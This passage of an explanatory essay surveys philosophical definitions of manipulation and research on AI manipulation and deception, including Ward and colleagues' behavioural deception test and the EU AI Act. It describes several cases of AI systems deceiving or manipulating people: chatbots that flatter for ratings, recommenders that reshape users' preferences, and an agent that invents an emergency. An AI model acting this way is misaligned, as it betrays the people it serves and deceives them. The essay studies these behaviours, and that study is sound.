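Anne and Ben have no reason to make their moves predictable to each other, because whatever one wins the other loses. But when two agents could both gain by cooperating, being unpredictable can make them miss that gain. Suppose that in a stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 if they catch a stag together, 3 for catching a hare alone, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if a hunter is at least 75% sure that the other will join in. Others won't hunt stags with someone who acts at random or hides his habits.

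Gan and colleagues show that a target can help both sides by falsely appearing cooperative. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0, and the other player gets −3. The leader chooses first. She knows that the follower will defect whatever she does, so she defects too, and both get −2. If he convinces her that he prefers to cooperate when she does, she commits to cooperating, and both get −1.

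This works only if he then cooperates, as the person he is imitating would. He could gain 1 more by defecting, but she would no longer trust him if they met again. To keep the benefit, he has to continue to do what she predicts, even though her prediction is based on a false impression he gave her of what he wants.

The threat in Alon and colleagues' detector also works only if the sender can predict that the receiver will refuse all further offers. Otherwise, the sender will carry on until the receiver ends the game, and both will lose.

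A target can often be open about how it will respond while hiding the worst terms it would accept. The buyer in the carpet shop might tell the seller that she always pays on time and will leave if he lies about the wool. Both facts give him a reason to deal with her honestly. But if she also tells him the highest price she would pay, he can charge her exactly that.

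## When does steering count as manipulation, and when is it wrong?

The buyer in the carpet shop steers the seller when she hides the highest price she would pay, but few people would call this manipulation. People do call sulking, guilt trips and nagging manipulation, though none of them requires a lie. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common.

Three cases help to compare their answers. The first two come from earlier examples, and the third is invented.

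- The prosecutor designs a test that flags every guilty defendant and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. He tells the judge exactly how it works.
- The adversary in the two-square game times the rewards so that players come to prefer one square, although both squares carry 25 rewards.
- A charity learns from a woman's chat history that her father died of a stroke. It sends her accurate figures about stroke research and asks for a donation.

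### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most definitions into three rough groups.

Some definitions hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. A strict reading covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. It leaves out nagging, because people have usually thought about what they're being nagged to do before they give in. A looser reading counts every non-rational influence, which includes too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may teach a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit gives an interviewer little evidence of what a candidate is like day to day, but neither seems manipulative.

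The judge reasons perfectly, so the prosecutor doesn't bypass her reason. Steering the players mostly doesn't seem to have bypassed theirs either, since it is sensible to prefer a square that has paid more often. Whether the charity bypasses reason depends on whether grief can be a reason to give.

Other definitions treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. The judge has no such fault, because she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. The players are right about what they have won so far, but they hold a false belief if they conclude that one square holds more rewards.

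The charity tells the woman nothing false, but it may still trick her if it leads her to give her father's death too much weight when she chooses between charities. Some philosophers think the charity manipulates her only if it believes she is giving the death too much weight, while others think the charity's opinion doesn't matter.

Definitions based on trickery don't cover nagging or emotional blackmail, where the target may understand everything. A third group of definitions therefore describes manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. In one example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. None of the three cases involves this kind of pressure, though the charity case would if the letter suggested that the woman's father would be ashamed of her for not giving.

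Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle argues that both work by causing the target to make a mistake. Trickery leads her to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads her to act against her better judgement. Shlomo Cohen and others think that no definition will cover every case, and that we call something manipulation when it resembles the clearest examples closely enough.

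### Hidden influence and indifference

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to hide an influence. Researchers still use versions of this definition for AI. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the system hides.

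The adversary manipulates the players, but the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge, because he hides nothing from her. The charity manipulates the woman if she can't easily find out why she received that letter. If the letter opened by explaining that the charity had seen her conversations with a chatbot, she could take that into account, and would probably throw the letter away.

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also be obvious. In one of his examples, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, an online marketing expert starts seeing adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

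Klenk also objects that hidden-influence accounts make manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer notices, then on these accounts the salesman apparently hasn't manipulated anyone. Susser and colleagues have a reasonable answer, since they distinguish trying to manipulate someone from succeeding. But that distinction doesn't help with the father, who isn't trying to hide anything.

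On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. He first called this *careless* influence, but changed the word to *indifferent* in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because many manipulators plan very carefully. His examples include a politician who uses good arguments only because she expects them to win votes.

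The prosecutor is much like this politician. His test gives the judge real evidence, but he chose it because it produces the most convictions. The adversary is indifferent too, since it was built only to increase choices of the target square. To judge the charity, we would need to know whether it would have sent a picture of a crying child instead if that had raised more money.

This definition has some awkward results. Two charities could send identical letters, and only one of them would be manipulative. Parents who get small children to behave without explaining why also count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he uses the word neutrally and thinks such manipulation is often permissible. He also acknowledges that the definition may class too many AI systems as manipulative.

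| Account | Prosecutor | Reward schedule | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence | No | Probably not | Yes, if grief isn't a reason to give |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes, if she gives her father's death too much weight |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, if she can't easily find out why she got the letter |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the charity would have sent whatever worked |

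The accounts disagree about the prosecutor because trickery depends on the target's state of mind, while indifference depends on why the influencer chose his method. The judge's beliefs are correct, so the prosecutor didn't trick her, but he was indifferent because he didn't choose his method to inform her. The trickery account is more useful for judging whether she can rely on her own verdicts, and the indifference account for deciding whether to trust him.

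### What can a machine intend?

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four criteria for machines, while denying that they add up to a settled definition:

- *Incentive*: influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
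- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves people worse off.

A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, or it may do something manipulative by accident. Suppose a recommender trying out random videos shows a lonely man one that frightens him into watching for hours. The system had an incentive to do this, the man didn't notice the influence, and it harmed him. If manipulation didn't also require intent, this accident would count.

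Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. To test for it, researchers need to know what the system predicts and values, but a language model doesn't store either as a readable list.

A more practical test is to change the effects of an action and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If a chatbot flatters users only when flattery gets it a higher rating, it probably flatters them for the rating. The experiment with Alice's 4 p.m. appointment was similar, but it changed what she wanted. A chatbot whose parameters no longer change may keep flattering users after flattery stops raising its rating, even though the training that produced it would have adapted. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether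 we count the training as part of the system.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception entirely through behaviour of this kind. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain the definition with a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A defender, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

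If the defender retreats whenever it is weak, the attacker attacks at those times, and the defender earns 3 when strong and 1 when weak, an average of 2.8. If the defender always defends, the attacker never attacks, and the defender earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. So the defender does best by always defending.

Ward and colleagues say that one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, a weak defender that defends instead of retreating deceives the attacker about its strength.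 The attacker acts as if it had seen a strong defender, and the defender would have retreated if it had been sure of not being attacked.

By this definition, the prosecutor also deceives the judge whenever the test flags an innocent defendant. The judge convicts, as she would given proof of guilt, and she would have acquitted given proof of innocence. Under the definition, she therefore counts as believing the defendant is guilty, even though she gives guilt a probability of exactly 50%. The attacker in the war game is in the same position as the judge, because it can know that 10% of the defenders it spares are weak. The definition lets researchers test for deception without direct access to an agent's beliefs, but it can't distinguish a false belief from a reasonable decision under uncertainty that turns out to be wrong.

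Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. In one method, they trained the defender as if its move couldn't affect the attacker. The defender became honest, but the method failed in a second game, where an agent could earn rewards only by influencing another agent's bet on a hidden number. Trained as if it had no influence, that agent learned nothing. Another method checked every new policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones. It produced honest and useful agents in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from. It also had to check every possible situation, which may be impractical outside such tiny games.

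### What makes manipulation wrong?

The obvious reason to call steering wrong is that it harms someone, though not always the person being steered. The prosecutor's test doesn't make the judge less accurate, but it leads her to convict 30 innocent defendants. In the two-square game, the player who chose the target square 70 times lost about 2 cents.

Manipulation can also help its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have done the right thing, but most people would still think it better if he had found another way, which suggests that harm isn't the only thing wrong with manipulation.

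A common explanation is that manipulation reduces people's *autonomy*, their ability to run their own lives. Tonya's case is difficult for this view too, because her friend helped her carry out her own decision. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that people might accept a good deal of manipulation, for example in courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that critics of online technology therefore need evidence that it reduces autonomy. Defenders can answer that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their chosen goals, even if the choice is still theirs.

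Others think manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the target. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to them as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators leave a person's ability to reason intact and use it for their own ends. This could explain why people often resent manipulation that leaves them no worse off.

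Unequal knowledge can make manipulation worse. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. If it had, teenagers would have had little chance of noticing the targeting or preparing for it, because they couldn't have built a comparable model of Facebook.

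Unequal knowledge isn't wrong in itself. Patients, for example, want doctors who understand them better than they understand their doctors. People with little power, such as children and prisoners, also use manipulation, and they may have no other way to get what they want.

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This seems to fit many cases in the earlier experiments. Poker players expect bluffs, and a judge expects a prosecutor to argue for one side. People who ask an assistant for financial advice expect it to be on their side, so an assistant with a hidden aim betrays them even if they lose nothing. The charity has no such relationship with the woman, but she trusted the chatbot with her father's story, and whoever passed it on may have betrayed that trust.

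Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation isn't a separate wrong. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right, such as a right to privacy. This directs attention to answerable questions, such as whether the charity had any right to read the conversations. But defenders of the view have to identify an independent right that is infringed in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and it isn't obvious which right the father violates when he makes his daughter feel guilty about New York.

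Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the person who planted it, most people would say the interrogator should do it. Some would say the manipulation is still bad in itself but is outweighed by the lives it saves, while others would say there is nothing wrong with it in this case. The difference matters if another method would work equally well without manipulation, because only the first group has a reason to insist on that method.

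### Steering people for their own good

Nudges are the most familiar example of steering people for their own benefit. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon says that 90% of people survive it than if she says that 10% die. She has to describe the risk one way or the other, so some defenders of nudges argue that choosing the way that is better for the patient isn't manipulative.

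The Stanford entry answers with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the doors close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse his. By the same reasoning, the surgeon can't justify her choice of words just by saying she had to choose some. She could also give both figures, although one would still have to come first.

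Susser and colleagues classify nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. Putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works best on people who don't notice it. They add that this placement may still be justified. The parents who paid their child to leave the park acted openly, so on this account they didn't manipulate him, although they changed his behaviour more than putting salad at eye level would.

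A ban on all deliberate influence would rule out teaching. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

### Consent and changed goals

Consent can make a difference, as when someone asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple, since the daughter who cancelled her trip knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but could still have gone.

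Consent also has to cover the influence in question. A user's agreement to an app's terms of service is weak evidence that she would accept a feed that plays on her fears. Many ethicists would say that consent obtained through manipulation doesn't count.

Consent becomes harder to judge when the influence changes what a person wants. In the earlier example, a woman's taste for outraged political stories grew after a week of seeing them. She might have refused to let a recommender change her taste if asked beforehand, but be glad of the change afterwards.

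One response is to compare her with how she would have changed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues point out that this requires deciding what "without" means. She could have had a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each might have changed her differently. She might even have become more extreme on her own, and it isn't clear that this would make it acceptable for a recommender to cause the same change.

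Another response is to ask her. Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and design the feed accordingly, then ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. But a system rewarded for later approval can earn more reward by changing what people approve of, much like the chatbots that learned to earn a thumbs-up. The system can't change wishes she stated beforehand, but relying only on those would rule out some good influences, such as a teacher who gets a reluctant student to love poetry. The choice between her earlier and later wishes is partly a judgement about which tastes are worth having, and better data can't settle that.

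### Manipulating an AI agent

An AI agent's *principal* is the person it acts for. If a shop tricks a shopping agent into buying an overpriced kettle, the principal pays for it. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* treats AI agents as possible targets of this kind of manipulation because each assistant shares its user's goals.

Manipulating an agent can also wrong other people. Suppose a patient's agent invents an emergency to get an appointment from a clinic's agent. The patient who would otherwise have had the appointment may suffer more than the clinic, which is the deceived agent's principal. A definition of manipulation based only on the target's losses would exclude the harm to that patient. But counting losses to everyone affected would make the definition too broad because, as a reader of the article objected, almost any message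 to a group leaves somebody worse off.

Whether manipulation can wrong the agent itself depends on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it harms the target, the agent would need a welfare of its own to be wronged. If it is wrong because it uses a person's reason against them, the agent would need to be the kind of reasoner that deserves respect. A shop can change what an agent does even if the agent meets neither condition, so evidence that agents respond to manipulation doesn't show whether it wrongs them.

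### Where the rules draw the line

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, with the same harm requirement.

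*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the Act was still a draft, proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to decide which techniques are "purposefully" manipulative. On this reading, a system has intent if its manipulation follows a systematic pattern rather than happening by chance. The paper also warned that covertness is a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. The final Act covers distorting people's behaviour as either an aim or an effect, and its preamble says the harm doesn't have to be intentional.

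If a court used software to design the prosecutor's test, the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though convicting an innocent person is a significant harm and the Act includes harm to people other than the target. This is because the judge knows how the test works and has more information than she would without it.

The reward schedule is hidden and distorts people's choices, but losing a few cents isn't significant harm. The same method in a gambling app could cost people their savings, and would then be much more likely to fall under the ban.

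The charity's letter is probably legal under this article. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy, and they don't treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. Grief also isn't one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b), although debt might count as part of someone's economic situation. A lender that used AI to find desperate people and sell them ruinous loans would therefore be at greater risk than the charity, even if everything it told them was true. (Privacy law might still forbid the charity to use the woman's conversations.)

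In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

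None of the three cases would come close to Google DeepMind's threshold, which is meant to identify dangerous abilities. An assistant far below that threshold could still betray the person it is advising. The Act also leaves out some wrongs, because it requires significant harm. Neither rule gives much support to the view that the charity wronged the woman by exploiting her grief, regardless of how much she gave or how accurate its figures were.
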